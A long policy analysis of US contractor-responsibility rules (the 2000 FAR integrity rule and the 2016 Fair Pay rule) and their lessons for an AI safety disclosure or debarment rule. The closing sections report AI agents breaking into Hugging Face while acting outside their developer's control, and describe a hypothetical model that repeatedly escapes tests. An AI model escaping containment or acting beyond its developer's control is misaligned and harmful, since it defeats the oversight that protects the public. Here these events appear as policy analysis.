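Since 1984, federal law has required contractors to have "a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics". The FAR Council believed that contracting officers were reluctant to apply this undefined standard, and its figures support that view. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Responsibility, Labor Relations Costs* (2000), agencies sent the Small Business Administration (SBA) only 20 findings that a small firm lacked integrity in fiscal years 1996 through 1999, and the SBA let 10 stand.

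Meanwhile, companies with poor legal records were winning large contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Contractor Responsibility Regulation*, a history of the dispute, cites two GAO reports from the mid-1990s. One found that 80 firms that had violated federal labor relations law received more than $23 billion in contracts in fiscal 1993, about 13 percent of the total. The other found that 261 firms that inspectors had cited for workplace safety violations had received $38 billion.

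Those totals overstate how widespread the problem was. Six of the 80 firms held almost 90 percent of the $23 billion, according to GAO's *Government Contracting* (2002). The safety report also counted initial charges without checking how the cases ended.

In February 1997, Vice President Al Gore promised action at a meeting of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. He said companies that wanted federal business had "better maintain a safe workplace and respect civil, human, and union rights".

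### Three versions in 18 months

The first proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Responsibility, Labor Relations Costs* (1999), would have let a contracting officer reject a bidder on "persuasive evidence" of repeated and substantial violations, even if no court or agency had ruled on them. It would also have required bidders to have suitable workplace practices in areas such as training and worker retention. The agencies received more than 1,500 letters, mostly from business groups that opposed the proposal.

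The Council published a revised proposal in the Federal Register on June 30, 2000. It dropped the requirement on workplace practices, told officers to consult agency lawyers before refusing a bidder over its integrity, and added a certification for bidders to sign. Opponents were not satisfied, and three weeks later the House voted 228 to 190 to deny funds for carrying out the proposal. But Congress left that provision out of the final spending law.

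| Subject | July 1999 proposal | June 2000 proposal | December 2000 final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Normally a final ruling; sometimes "persuasive evidence" of a pattern | Officer may consider all relevant credible information | Officer must consider all relevant credible information |
| What counts most | Not ranked | Decisions from the past three years | Violations adjudicated in the past three years, with types of evidence ranked |
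| A single violation | Not enough without a final ruling | Not addressed | Normally not enough |
| Advice for the officer | None | Agency lawyers | Agency lawyers |
| Certification | None, but the agencies invited suggestions | Bidders explain any violation when they bid | Bidders check a box and explain if asked |

### What the final rule required

The final rule took effect on January 19, 2001, the Clinton administration's last full day. Under it, a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics included "satisfactory compliance with the law", and the text listed tax, labor and employment, environmental, antitrust and consumer protection law.

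Officers had to rank the evidence, with convictions and civil judgments for contract fraud, bid rigging, bribery and similar offenses first, then indictments for those offenses, and violations in the five named fields last. The rule also directed officers to look for "repeated, pervasive, or significant" violations and to give credit to companies that had corrected their misconduct under an administrative agreement.

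Bidders on contracts above $100,000 had to certify whether, in the past three years and under any of the five bodies of law, they had been convicted of a felony, lost a civil case brought by the federal government, or been found in an administrative decision to have committed a willful violation. They also had to report pending felony indictments.

A separate part of the rule limited what contractors could bill the government under cost-reimbursement contracts. They could no longer bill for campaigns for or against a union, or for the legal costs of a civil or administrative case that a government had brought and that ended in a finding against them. Previously, a contractor that lost a labor case could still charge its defense to taxpayers if it avoided a monetary penalty. POGO supported closing that gap.

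### The arguments for and against

The AFL-CIO, civil rights organizations and environmental groups supported the rule, hoping it would encourage companies to obey the law in all their business, not only on federal contracts. The Council argued more narrowly that a company that respects the law is more likely to perform honestly. It added that officers already had to judge integrity before every award, so guidance would make their decisions less arbitrary.

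Business groups answered that the guidance was too vague to have that effect. The US Chamber of Commerce counted more than 300 statutes that an officer might have to consider. The rule did not define a "significant" violation, so two officers could read the same record and reach opposite conclusions.

Opponents also feared that officers would act on unproven allegations. ISHN's *Business community pleased with repeal of blacklisting reg* quotes the complaint that the rule "clearly invited abuse from disgruntled employees, labor unions, competitors and others". That complaint was overstated by December 2000, since the certification left out mere complaints and the rule gave most weight to decided cases. But officers still had to consider pending indictments, and the Council explained that they must also consider administrative complaints and private lawsuits if relevant and credible.

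Two federal agencies also objected. EPA, which already excluded companies for environmental misconduct, considered debarment a far more efficient remedy. The Council replied that a company's absence from the exclusion list doesn't prove it is honest. That reply is sound, because the contracting officer must still make a separate finding of responsibility.

GSA's objection was harder to answer. It warned that contracting officers would not have a "feel" for how serious many of the offenses were, and that more detailed guidance would not fix this. The Council relied on agency lawyers to make up for what the officers lacked, but a lawyer who specializes in contracts may know little more about air pollution permits than the officer does.

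### How much would officers have learned?

To test how the certification would have worked, GAO later searched federal enforcement cases closed during the previous three years for 16,819 companies that had won new contracts of at least $100,000 in fiscal 2000. Courts or administrative bodies had found violations by 39 of them, but only seven would have had to report a violation on the form. In 30 labor board cases, for example, the board had found a violation but had not specifically called it willful.

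Another 3,403 contractors appeared in cases that mostly ended without a ruling, usually through a settlement. The certification did not cover settlements, even though the rule directed officers to consider them. GAO matched cases by company name and searched only federal records, so it probably missed some violations. Even so, officers would have learned very little from the form about most of the companies that had been in trouble with regulators.

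Officers had no central record to search, and most of the 32 GAO contacted had no timely access to enforcement databases. Much of what they found might also have been trivial. The Internal Revenue Service had penalized 7,864 of 13,058 contractors over roughly the same period, but the median total penalty was $1,944. A standard of "satisfactory compliance" with tax law is not much use if 60 percent of contractors have been penalized and officers can't tell which penalties matter.

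The Council estimated that the certification would take bidders 505,000 hours a year, including 180,000 hours of recordkeeping, or roughly 10 hours for each of about 50,000 bidders. The AFL-CIO thought the burden would be small because companies already gathered similar information for insurers, investors and some state contracts. But of the 43 contractors that told GAO whether they could track every type of enforcement action against them, 18 said they could not.

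### How the Bush administration removed it

The Business Roundtable, the Chamber of Commerce and three other business associations sued on December 22, 2000, two days after the Council published the rule. On January 31, 2001, Al Matera, chairman of the council that handles FAR changes for civilian agencies, authorized those agencies to suspend the rule through class deviations. Matera had sent in GSA's objections the previous August and signed the final rule in December. GSA and the Departments of Transportation and the Interior were among those that suspended the rule this way, and NASA suspended it under its own authority.

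Suspending the rule through class deviations was legally doubtful, because the FAR allows such deviations to meet an agency's particular needs and the rule had already taken effect. The Congressional Research Service advised senators that a court could well find the suspension unlawful.

The Defense Department did not suspend the rule, but one Army contract suggests the rule made little difference there. In March 2001, the Army awarded $33 million to Eagle Global Logistics, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had accused of widespread racial and gender discrimination. According to Government Executive's *Bush administration scraps contractor responsibility rule* (2001), the Army checked the list of excluded companies but did not look for adverse reports from bodies such as the Commission. If the Army had opened the competition after January 19, the rule should have applied.

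On April 3, the Council suspended the rule for all agencies and proposed to revoke it. The business groups then withdrew their lawsuit. The Council explained in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Responsibility, Labor Relations Costs* (2001) that thirty days had not been long enough for officers to be trained or for companies to set up systems to track their compliance, and that a company that signed a false certification could face criminal penalties. It added that officers could consider violations of the laws the rule had named, as they could before the rule.

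The final revocation appeared in the Federal Register on December 27, two days before the suspension was due to expire. The Council wrote, "We support the objective but find the vehicle unworkable and defective." It decided that debarment was the better tool, because a trained official would make one decision for the whole government and the company would have a chance to defend itself. It also pointed out that neither the contracting officer nor the agency's lawyer was necessarily an expert in the laws concerned.

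The Council was right about the lack of expertise, but it gave no evidence that debarring officials knew more about labor or antitrust law. EPA's debarring official might well understand pollution cases, while one at another agency might have no background in them.

A group that had supported the rule complained in the Center for Effective Government's *Administration Kills Contractor Responsibility Rule* (2002) that the administration had revoked it quietly, two days after Christmas. The date was convenient for avoiding attention, but the Council had held a public meeting in June and received 4,698 comments on the proposed revocation.

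The Council's position gained some support in March 2002, when GSA suspended Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, from new contracts the day after prosecutors indicted Andersen for destroying documents. GSA evidently didn't need the rule to act on a corporate scandal. But an indictment for a serious crime is an easy case for suspension, and we can infer little from it about how agencies would treat a company that had settled dozens of safety violations.

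### Why revocation was easy

The Council had called the rule a clarification of existing law. This let the rule avoid a White House budget office review and a formal cost-benefit analysis, but also made it easy to remove. No statute required the more detailed version, so the new Council could delete the text, and it could truthfully tell the public that contractors still needed a satisfactory record of integrity.

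The rule's late publication also made it easier to revoke. The Council noted in April that the public had not yet had time to rely on the rule, and few officers could have become used to applying it. The lawsuit gave the new administration another reason to stop the rule, and Matera's memorandum cited it. Publishing the rule two years earlier would have allowed time for training and perhaps won over some officers, but a determined new administration could still have revoked it.

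Supporters then turned to Congress, where Representative Albert Wynn introduced a bill in March 2002 to write very similar requirements into statute. Neither committee that received the bill acted on it.

### The same weakness in an AI rule

A new rule that added AI safety law to the meaning of "integrity and business ethics" would run into the problem GSA identified. A contracting officer buying a chatbot for a parks agency might learn that the developer had skipped a test for biological risks promised in its safety framework. The officer would have to decide whether the test was important, whether a later test made up for skipping it, and whether the lapse was "significant". An agency lawyer could explain what California's SB 53 requires but probably couldn't judge the test.

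The officer would also have fewer rulings to rely on than in 2000, when labor boards, environmental regulators and courts had been deciding cases for decades. State laws on frontier AI are too new to have produced much of a record. Developers might settle many of the cases that states do bring, and a form like the one from 2000 would miss those settlements.

A workable AI rule would need a technical body to examine each lapse once, assess its seriousness and give every agency the same written advice. The contracting officer would then decide only whether the lapse mattered for the purchase at hand. The body would have to be staffed and ready before the rule took effect, because the Council's first justification for suspending the 2000 rule was that nobody was prepared to apply it. The Obama administration's later rule on labor violations gave contracting officers specialist advisers, but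 Congress repealed it.

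## Why did Congress repeal the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces rule?

Congress repealed the rule in March 2017 because the Republican majority thought the rule was costly and unfair to accused companies, and because the new president, Donald Trump, was willing to sign the repeal. President Obama, whose executive order had led to the rule, would presumably have vetoed the repeal. A federal judge in Texas had already blocked most of the rule, partly because it would have made contractors report accusations that no judge had ruled on. Unlike the revocation of the 2000 contractor responsibility rule, the repeal barred agencies from issuing a substantially similar rule without a new law.

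### The evidence for a new rule

GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2010) checked whether companies with federal contracts in 2009 were behind any of the 50 largest back-wage assessments or the 50 largest workplace safety penalties in closed cases from fiscal 2005 through 2009. Twenty-five of the wage assessments were against 20 contractors, which received more than $9 billion in contracts that year. Eight of the safety penalties were against seven other contractors. No agency had suspended or debarred any of the 27.

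GAO did not ask contracting officers whether they had considered the violations, so its study can't show that the officers ignored them. The FAR Council later cited the study in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces* (2016) for the claim that contractors accounted for almost two-thirds of the largest wage cases and almost 40 percent of the largest safety penalties, but GAO's own counts work out to 50 percent and 16 percent.

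*Acting Responsibly?* (2013), a similar study by Democratic staff on the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, covered 2007 through 2012. It found that large contractors accounted for 58 of the 200 largest safety penalties and back-wage awards. The 49 companies involved had committed 1,776 violations and paid $196 million in penalties and assessments. They received $81 billion in federal contracts in fiscal 2012.

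These figures don't show that contractors were much worse than other employers. Contractors accounted for 29 percent of the largest cases, and the staff estimated that companies with federal contracts employed 22 percent of American workers. Large employers also tend to attract the largest penalties. The staff had a stronger case on procedure, finding that contracting officers lacked the data to find violations and the tools to judge them. The Labor Department also appeared never to have used its general debarment powers over wage or safety violations.

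The administration argued that companies that obey labor law also do better work for the government, but its evidence was thin. The FAR Council cited a study by the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, which found significant performance problems at a quarter of 28 contractors with serious workplace violations. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate among other contractors. Another study found that companies with labor violations were more than five times as likely as those without to get a low performance rating, but it covered only 30 construction contractors in New York City.

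### How the rule would have worked

President Obama issued Executive Order 13673, *Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces* (Federal Register, 2014), on July 31, 2014. Companies bidding on federal contracts above $500,000 would have to disclose any court judgment, arbitration decision or "administrative merits determination" against them in the previous three years under 14 federal labor laws and executive orders, or equivalent state laws. These laws and orders covered wages, workplace safety, union rights, family leave and discrimination. The winning company would have to update its disclosures every six months. Subcontractors would also have to make disclosures for subcontracts above $500,000, except those for off-the-shelf items.

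The Labor Department's guidance defined "administrative merits determination" broadly. The term included a safety inspector's citation, a complaint from the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, and a letter from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) finding reasonable cause to suspect discrimination, all of which a company could still contest.

Each agency would appoint a senior official as labor compliance adviser to help contracting officers decide whether violations were serious, repeated, willful or pervasive. Where the labor laws did not define these terms, the order set out what the Labor Department should consider in defining them.

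| Term | What the order asked |
|---|---|
| Serious | How many workers did the violation affect, how much harm or risk did it cause, and how large were the damages or fines? |
| Repeated | Had the company violated the same or a substantially similar requirement in the past three years? |
| Willful | Did the company know that the law prohibited its conduct, or show reckless disregard or plain indifference? |
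| Pervasive | How many violations were there relative to the size of the company? |

Suppose a cleaning company bids on a $2 million contract two months after inspectors cite it for storing chemicals unsafely. It would disclose the citation and could explain how it had fixed the problem. The adviser would then have three business days to send the contracting officer a written assessment. A single violation usually would not disqualify the company.

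If inspectors had cited the company for the same hazard a year earlier, the adviser might recommend a labor compliance agreement, in which the company would promise an enforcement agency, such as the Labor Department, to make specific improvements. The officer could then award the contract. If the company refused the agreement, the officer could find it nonresponsible or refer it to the suspending and debarring official.

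The order also required contractors to give workers a statement of their hours and pay. On contracts above $1 million, other than those for commercial items, it barred employers from requiring workers to agree in advance to arbitrate claims of discrimination or sexual assault.

The FAR Council received about 12,600 responses to its proposal and published the final rule on August 25, 2016, to take effect on October 25. For the first six months, only bidders on contracts worth at least $50 million would have to make disclosures. The disclosures would initially go back one year, and this period would grow to three years by October 2018.

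### Why a judge blocked it

Two associations of construction contractors and one of security companies sued. On October 24, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Judge Marcia Crone blocked most of it nationwide in *Associated Builders and Contractors of Southeast Texas v. Rung*, but let the pay statement requirement go ahead. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2016) was a preliminary ruling, so she decided only that the challengers were likely to win.

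The order relied on the Procurement Act, which lets the president set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. Crone found that the Act did not authorize the new disclosures or the disqualification of companies over them. Most of the labor laws on the list already specify who decides whether a company has broken them and what the penalty is. The few that allow the government to exclude a company from contracts require a final ruling first.

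She relied on *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of federal labor relations law. Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, but the Court held that it was regulating them, because the violations had nothing to do with the companies' work for the state. *Gould* concerned a state interfering with a federal law, so it doesn't automatically limit the federal government's own purchasing. But a federal appeals court had applied similar reasoning to an executive order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996).

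**Compelled speech.** Much of what contractors disclosed would have been public in FAPIIS. Crone compared this to a securities rule that made companies report whether they used minerals from war zones. An appeals court had rejected that rule under the First Amendment, objecting that it made a company "publicly condemn itself". The government replied that contractors would be disclosing facts and could add their own explanations. Crone held that an unproven determination was only an agency employee's opinion, and that letting contractors explain it did not cure the violation.

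On due process, Crone cited *Old Dominion Dairy* and found that contractors would have to report accusations and defend themselves against them without a hearing on whether they were true. This part of her reasoning is less convincing, because the rule let a company explain itself before the officer decided, which is roughly the opportunity to respond that *Old Dominion* required. But if the company denies the violation altogether, an explanation to a contracting officer is a poor substitute for a hearing.

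All these objections centered on the use of unproven accusations. Crone noted that the EEOC issued more than 3,000 reasonable-cause notices a year but took only about 150 cases to court, and that the labor board's general counsel issued more than 1,200 complaints a year. But the board's staff won 88 percent of their cases before administrative judges and the board itself in fiscal 2015, so a labor board complaint was fairly good evidence of a violation. The EEOC's notices were harder to assess because so few cases reached a court. A narrower rule might have required companies to report labor board complaints but not EEOC notices.

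Crone's position on unproven accusations is also hard to reconcile with existing practice. The government's lawyers argued that contractors already had to disclose cases that were not final. She answered that FAPIIS covered only concluded proceedings connected with federal contracts and grants. She did not discuss form 52.209-5, on which bidders report whether they face pending criminal charges. However, federal felony charges usually require a grand jury to find probable cause, whereas an inspector acting alone can issue a citation.

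Crone also considered the rule arbitrary. The advisers needed no particular qualifications, and she doubted they could assess complex cases in three days. Congress had made this problem worse in December 2015 by denying the Labor Department money for an office to train the advisers.

### Was it worth the cost?

The government estimated that the rule would cost contractors $458 million and agencies about $16 million in its first year, but could not quantify the benefits. Representative Jason Chaffetz, who opened the House debate for the Republicans, said in the Congressional Record's *Disapproving a Rule Submitted by the Department of Defense* (2017) that taxpayers would ultimately pay. He put federal contract spending at more than $470 billion in fiscal 2016, so the estimated first-year cost was about 0.1 percent of that spending.

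The average does not show the burden on smaller companies, which would have had to build systems to track violations whether or not they had any. More than half of the respondents to a survey by Associated Builders and Contractors, the lead plaintiff's national organization, said the rule would make them give up federal contracts. The organization was suing over the rule, so it is not a neutral source, and companies may be more likely to say they would leave than to do so.

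Chaffetz added that first-time vendors had fallen from 24 percent of federal suppliers in 2007 to 13 percent in 2016. The disclosure requirement had never taken effect, so it could not have caused that decline. At most, the figures were a reason to be careful about adding burdens.

Supporters of the rule answered that law-abiding companies were already at a disadvantage, because competitors could underbid them by cutting corners on wages and safety. Senator Richard Blumenthal said in the Congressional Record for March 6 that most companies would only have to check a box to confirm that they complied with the law. That understates the work, since a large company would have to search the records of all its workplaces before it could truthfully check the box.

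The dispute over fairness mainly concerned what counted as a violation. Representative Virginia Foxx, the resolution's lead sponsor, said officials could treat employers as "guilty until proven innocent". Representative Bobby Scott replied that companies would report only cases in which an agency had investigated and found a violation. Foxx exaggerated, because the contracting officer had to consider the company's response and could still award the contract. But Scott's description did not fit a labor board complaint, which begins a case before the board.

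Scott answered the "blacklisting" label better by citing testimony from a coalition of 20,000 construction contractors that the order gave companies more rights and remedies than existing FAR procedures did. Officers could already reject a bidder over labor violations, and under the new process they would have had expert advice and the option of a compliance agreement. Republicans preferred suspension and debarment, although the Senate staff had found that agencies rarely used either over labor violations.

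### How Congress canceled the rule

The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO. According to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, Congress has 60 days to use a special process to disapprove a rule. If both chambers pass a resolution and the president signs it, the rule has no force. The Senate can pass the resolution by simple majority because the Act limits debate, which prevents a filibuster.

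The Act also gives a new Congress its own chance to review rules that arrived near the end of the previous session. GAO received the Fair Pay rule on August 22, 2016, according to its *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces* (2016), late enough for the next Congress to cancel it. The administration had taken 25 months to turn the order into a final rule. If it had finished a few months sooner, the new Congress probably could not have used the Act to cancel the rule, though the next administration could still have revoked it through ordinary rulemaking.

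The House passed the resolution 236 to 187 on February 2, 2017. LegiScan's *US HJR37* (2017) records that the Senate voted 51 to 46 on March 2 to take it up and passed it 49 to 48 on March 6. Trump signed it on March 27, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the rule.

The resolution canceled only the FAR rule, so the administration had to remove Obama's executive order and the Labor Department's guidance separately. ELInfoNet's *Trump Signs Legislation and Issues Order Ending Obama-Era Fair Pay* reports that Trump issued an order ending Obama's. The department withdrew its guidance that November.

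Congress also ended the pay statement requirement, which had been in force since January 1 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Repeals Controversial Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces Regulations*, 2017). The judge had separated that requirement from the disputed ones, but a resolution under the Act cancels a whole rule. If the FAR Council had issued the pay statement requirement as its own rule, Congress would have had to vote separately to cancel it.

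### What could an AI disclosure rule copy?

The labor order's severity scale would be useful for AI, with some changes. The definition of "willful" would need almost no change and would distinguish a developer that knowingly skipped a required safety test from one that misunderstood the requirement. An adviser deciding whether a lapse was "serious" would need to consider what the model could do, who had access to it and whether an agency was using it. "Pervasive" would work less well if it depended on company size, because even a large developer may release only a few major models a year. The share of releases with missed tests would be a better measure.

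Compliance agreements could also save agencies from repeating the same work. The order directed the Labor Department to let companies reach these agreements before bidding. A developer with a containment failure could agree on repairs with one technical agency, and contracting officers at other agencies could rely on that agreement. The technical agency would need qualified staff and reliable funding, which the labor advisers lacked.

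The $500,000 threshold would be a mistake for AI because it could have exempted the $1 OneGov deals. A rule could instead apply to any developer whose model handles sensitive government data or can act on government networks.

### How would the injunction's reasoning affect it?

Crone's decision does not bind other courts, but her reasoning suggests how developers might challenge an AI disclosure rule. Their argument about statutory authority would be weaker in one respect, because Crone relied on detailed federal labor laws with their own penalties, and Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI safety. If Congress passed one with its own enforcement system, developers could argue that agencies may not add disqualification from contracts.

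*Gould* would be a greater problem for a rule covering everything a developer does. An agency can easily explain why it wants to know about failures in a model it is buying, or in the controls that protect that model, but it would find it much harder to explain why it needs reports about an unrelated product it will never use.

The First Amendment risk depends on what developers must disclose and to whom. A rule requiring a confidential report to the agency on what a model did and how the developer responded would be much easier to defend than one requiring the developer to publicly announce a violation of its safety framework that it might dispute. Confidential reports would also keep security details from attackers, but the public would learn less.

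An AI rule limited to final court or agency findings would avoid most of Crone's objections but would produce very little information, because state laws on frontier AI are new. Requiring developers to report every accusation by a state attorney general would repeat the labor rule's main weakness. Agencies could instead ask for test results, incident logs and other records of what happened. The developer could then correct mistakes and respond to the adviser's assessment before the officer decided.

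### Could the 2017 repeal block an AI rule?

The repeal probably would not block a rule limited to AI safety. The Act bars an agency from reissuing a canceled rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law authorizes it, but it doesn't define that phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*. The 2016 rule concerned labor violations, pay statements and arbitration, while an AI rule would cover different conduct and rely on different evidence, even if it kept the earlier rule's advisers and severity scale.

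A broader rule, such as one requiring contractors to disclose violations of AI, labor and environmental law together, would be riskier because opponents could reasonably argue that the FAR Council had brought back much of the rule Congress rejected.

Congress would be more likely than a court to enforce the bar. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is the Effect of Enacting a Congressional Review Act Resolution* explains that the Act exempts its determinations from judicial review and that most courts have refused to hear claims under it. But Reason's *Does the Congressional Review Act Bar the FCC's Data Breach Reporting Rule?* describes a case in which a federal appeals court considered whether a new rule was too similar to a canceled one. Agencies have also successfully issued new rules on the subjects of canceled ones, as the Labor Department did in 2019 and the Securities and Exchange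 Commission did in January 2021.

The greater danger is that a future Congress would use the Act to cancel the AI rule itself. Congress canceled only one rule this way before 2017, but *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes the Act's expanding use. If Congress canceled an AI disclosure rule, even a later administration that supported disclosure would need a new law to issue a substantially similar one. An administration near the end of its term might therefore do less lasting harm to its cause by leaving a contested AI rule unfinished.

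It could also negotiate disclosure terms in individual contracts. The Act defines "rule" broadly, but its exceptions include rules of particular applicability. A term negotiated with one developer would therefore probably not count as a rule, though a standard clause for every AI contract might.

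## Would writing exclusion into a statute make it last?

Exclusion would be much harder to repeal if it were in a statute than in a FAR rule or an executive order, but officials might still rarely apply it. Since the 1930s, Congress has passed laws that exclude contractors for particular violations, and several remain in force. Neither of the main 2026 bills on AI accidents, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, appears to exclude developers from federal contracts, but both could lead to convictions or court judgments that a debarring official could use.

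### How statutory debarment works

In an ordinary debarment, an official decides whether the government can trust a company now. Statutory debarment applies when Congress has already decided that a particular violation leads to exclusion, so a company becomes ineligible once a court or agency finds the violation. Under the strictest laws, this happens even if the company has reformed.

The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act use a narrow form of statutory exclusion. If a court convicts a company of a crime under either law, agencies may not sign new contracts for work at the facility where the violation occurred. The ban lasts until EPA certifies that the company has corrected the problem. Suppose a court convicts a chemical company of knowingly releasing a toxic gas from its Ohio plant. The Army could no longer buy chemicals from that plant, but it could still buy from the company's Texas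 plant unless EPA used its power under the Clean Air Act to extend the ban.

The Davis-Bacon Act and the Service Contract Act exclude contractors more broadly. They require contractors to pay prevailing local wages on federal construction and service contracts, and a contractor that violates either act can lose all new federal contracts for three years.

Appropriations acts contain a weaker provision, which stops agencies from dealing with a corporation recently convicted of a felony until an official has considered excluding it.

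| | Clean Air and Clean Water Acts | Davis-Bacon Act | Service Contract Act | Appropriations acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conviction for a crime under the Act | Disregard of obligations to workers on federal construction | Violation of the Act on a federal service contract | Corporation's federal felony conviction in the past 24 months, if the agency knows of it |
| Decision-maker | Court convicts; EPA certifies the correction | Labor Department | Labor Department | Court convicts; a debarring official considers exclusion |
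| Length | Until EPA certifies the correction | Three years | Three years | Until an official finds exclusion unnecessary, or 24 months after the conviction |
| Scope | New contracts performed at the facility; EPA can add other facilities under the Clean Air Act | New federal contracts, including with firms in which the violator has an interest | New federal contracts, including with firms in which the violator has a substantial interest | New contracts, grants and loans to the corporation |
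| Waiver | President, in the "paramount interest" of the country, with notice to Congress | None for an individual contractor | Labor Secretary can spare a contractor in "unusual circumstances" | No separate waiver |
| Route back | Correct the problem | Wait three years | Wait three years | Persuade an official that exclusion is unnecessary |

The environmental laws are the best model for AI because a company can end the ban by fixing what went wrong. Under the Clean Air Act, a company convicted of falsifying its pollution records must correct both the records and any related pollution violation. An AI law could similarly require a developer that lied about a safety test to run the test and fix any weakness it revealed.

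The "facility" would be harder to define. After BP's exploration company pleaded guilty to a Clean Water Act offense over the Deepwater Horizon spill, EPA applied the ban to the company's headquarters in Houston, hundreds of miles from the well. An AI model can run in dozens of data centers that may have nothing to do with a failed test. A ban would make more sense if it covered every model that relied on the controls that failed.

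### Is certainty worth the loss of discretion?

A statutory ban states the offense and its consequence in advance, so a developer could not claim unfair surprise, as it could if debarred under the FAR's catch-all cause.

Automatic exclusion could also deter more misconduct. By POGO's count, agencies excluded perhaps one in 16 large contractors with convictions, so an automatic ban would have made exclusion after a conviction about 16 times as likely. Convictions would have had to fall to one-sixteenth of their number to cancel that effect. Prosecutors might well win fewer, since a company facing a ban has more reason to fight the charge or seek a plea to an offense that doesn't trigger the ban.

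Officials can soften a supposedly mandatory rule, as they have under the labor laws. According to Yukins and Drabkin, the Labor Department has debarred remarkably few companies under those laws because it is reluctant to close a company if that would hurt its workers. A company that loses its federal business may also be unable to pay the wages it owes. The department therefore usually lets companies correct their violations instead. An official responsible for AI might do the same if excluding a developer would leave it with less money to repair its safeguards.

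Automatic exclusion also conflicts with the principle that the government may exclude companies only to protect itself. Suppose a construction firm underpays its workers, repays them all within a month and replaces the managers responsible. If the Labor Department puts the firm on the Davis-Bacon list anyway, the firm will stay there for three years. Congress can require this because the FAR's ban on punishment does not bind Congress, but the exclusion is hard to defend as a precaution.

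A broad trigger could do considerable harm to supply. Yukins and Drabkin report that repeat or willful violators of the main federal wage law received a quarter of the money the Pentagon committed to its 100 largest contractors. Banning AI developers after any break-in by a model would have excluded both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, while a ban that required proof of dishonesty might have excluded neither.

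A federal ban can also spread to state and local governments. They often ask bidders whether they have been debarred, and some automatically exclude any company with a federal debarment. Even if Congress meant to ban only one model, a state that checks only whether the company is excluded could end up banning everything the company sells.

### Which instruments are hardest to undo?

The table ranks the main ways of creating an exclusion policy from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

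| Instrument | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | The agency | A new memo |
| Standard contract clause | The agency, for new contracts | A new class deviation, if a deviation created the clause |
| Executive order | The president | A new order |
| FAR rule | The FAR Council, or Congress with the president | Rulemaking, or a resolution under the Congressional Review Act |
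| Statute | Congress with the president | A new law, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto |

The order of the first three is debatable. An agency can drop a clause from future contracts in days, but the clause still binds companies that have already signed it. If an administration put a safety clause into five-year contracts in its last year, the clause could outlast the next president's term. But the new administration could choose not to enforce the clause or agree with contractors to delete it, and few contractors would object.

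A FAR rule is easier to undo than its place in the table suggests. Civilian agencies began suspending the 2000 contractor responsibility rule within weeks of one change of president, and Congress canceled the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces rule within months of another.

A statute is more durable because a new president can't repeal it alone. Congress added the three-year ban to the Davis-Bacon Act in 1935 and created the Clean Air Act's contractor ban in 1970, and both have lasted under presidents of both parties. These are examples of bans that survived, so they don't show how many others Congress has repealed. The felony provision in appropriations acts is much less secure because it lapses unless Congress renews it.

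Congress can also weaken a statute without repealing it. It could refuse to fund the office that certifies corrections, as it denied the Labor Department money to train advisers for the Fair Pay rule. A hostile administration could decline to bring cases. For a ban to last in practice, someone outside the administration would need to be able to trigger it.

### Does the FRONTIER Act exclude anyone?

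The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no provision excluding developers from federal contracts. As introduced, it would require large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

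Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", a term that includes losing control of a frontier model. They could not knowingly make false statements in the reports they publish when releasing a model. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation.

Those penalties could help a debarring official justify debarment. A civil judgment that a developer lied about its tests would fit the FAR's existing cause for debarment over false statements, though a judgment for a late report would be much weaker support.

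The bill would create one serious crime. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary could order the developer to stop developing, releasing or using it. Anyone who willfully violated the order could face up to 10 years in prison. The crime would presumably be a felony for a corporation, so the provision in appropriations acts would require an official to consider excluding a corporation convicted of it. Very few cases would reach that point, because a developer would have to defy the secretary's order.

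An honest company might generate little evidence. Under the bill, the July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been a critical safety incident, because OpenAI's agents acted outside the company's control. But the bill would have imposed no penalty and produced no judgment if OpenAI had reported the break-in within 72 hours and followed its framework. The Justice Department could have sued if OpenAI had broken its framework or concealed the attack.

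The bill could make it harder to debar a developer on the ground that its model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a model's development, deployment or internal use on that ground only through emergency orders. A developer could sue to stop them from imposing such limits any other way.

Suppose the Navy debars Northlake, the invented developer, because its model keeps escaping from tests and might shut down hospitals. Northlake could argue that the debarment limits the model's deployment, which the bill defines as making the model available to others. It could add that, under the bill, an emergency order can impose a restriction on just one category of users. The Navy would answer that it had only declined to buy the model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary of the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan,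 gives the Navy's answer some support because it describes this provision as covering actions that "restrict a frontier model".

The Navy could avoid most of this dispute by basing the debarment on Northlake's dishonesty. An administrative agreement that made Northlake's eligibility depend on stopping its riskiest tests would be easier to challenge, because the bill's wording includes "conditioning" a model's development. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that preserves the federal government's ordinary power to choose its suppliers, as the bill already does for states.

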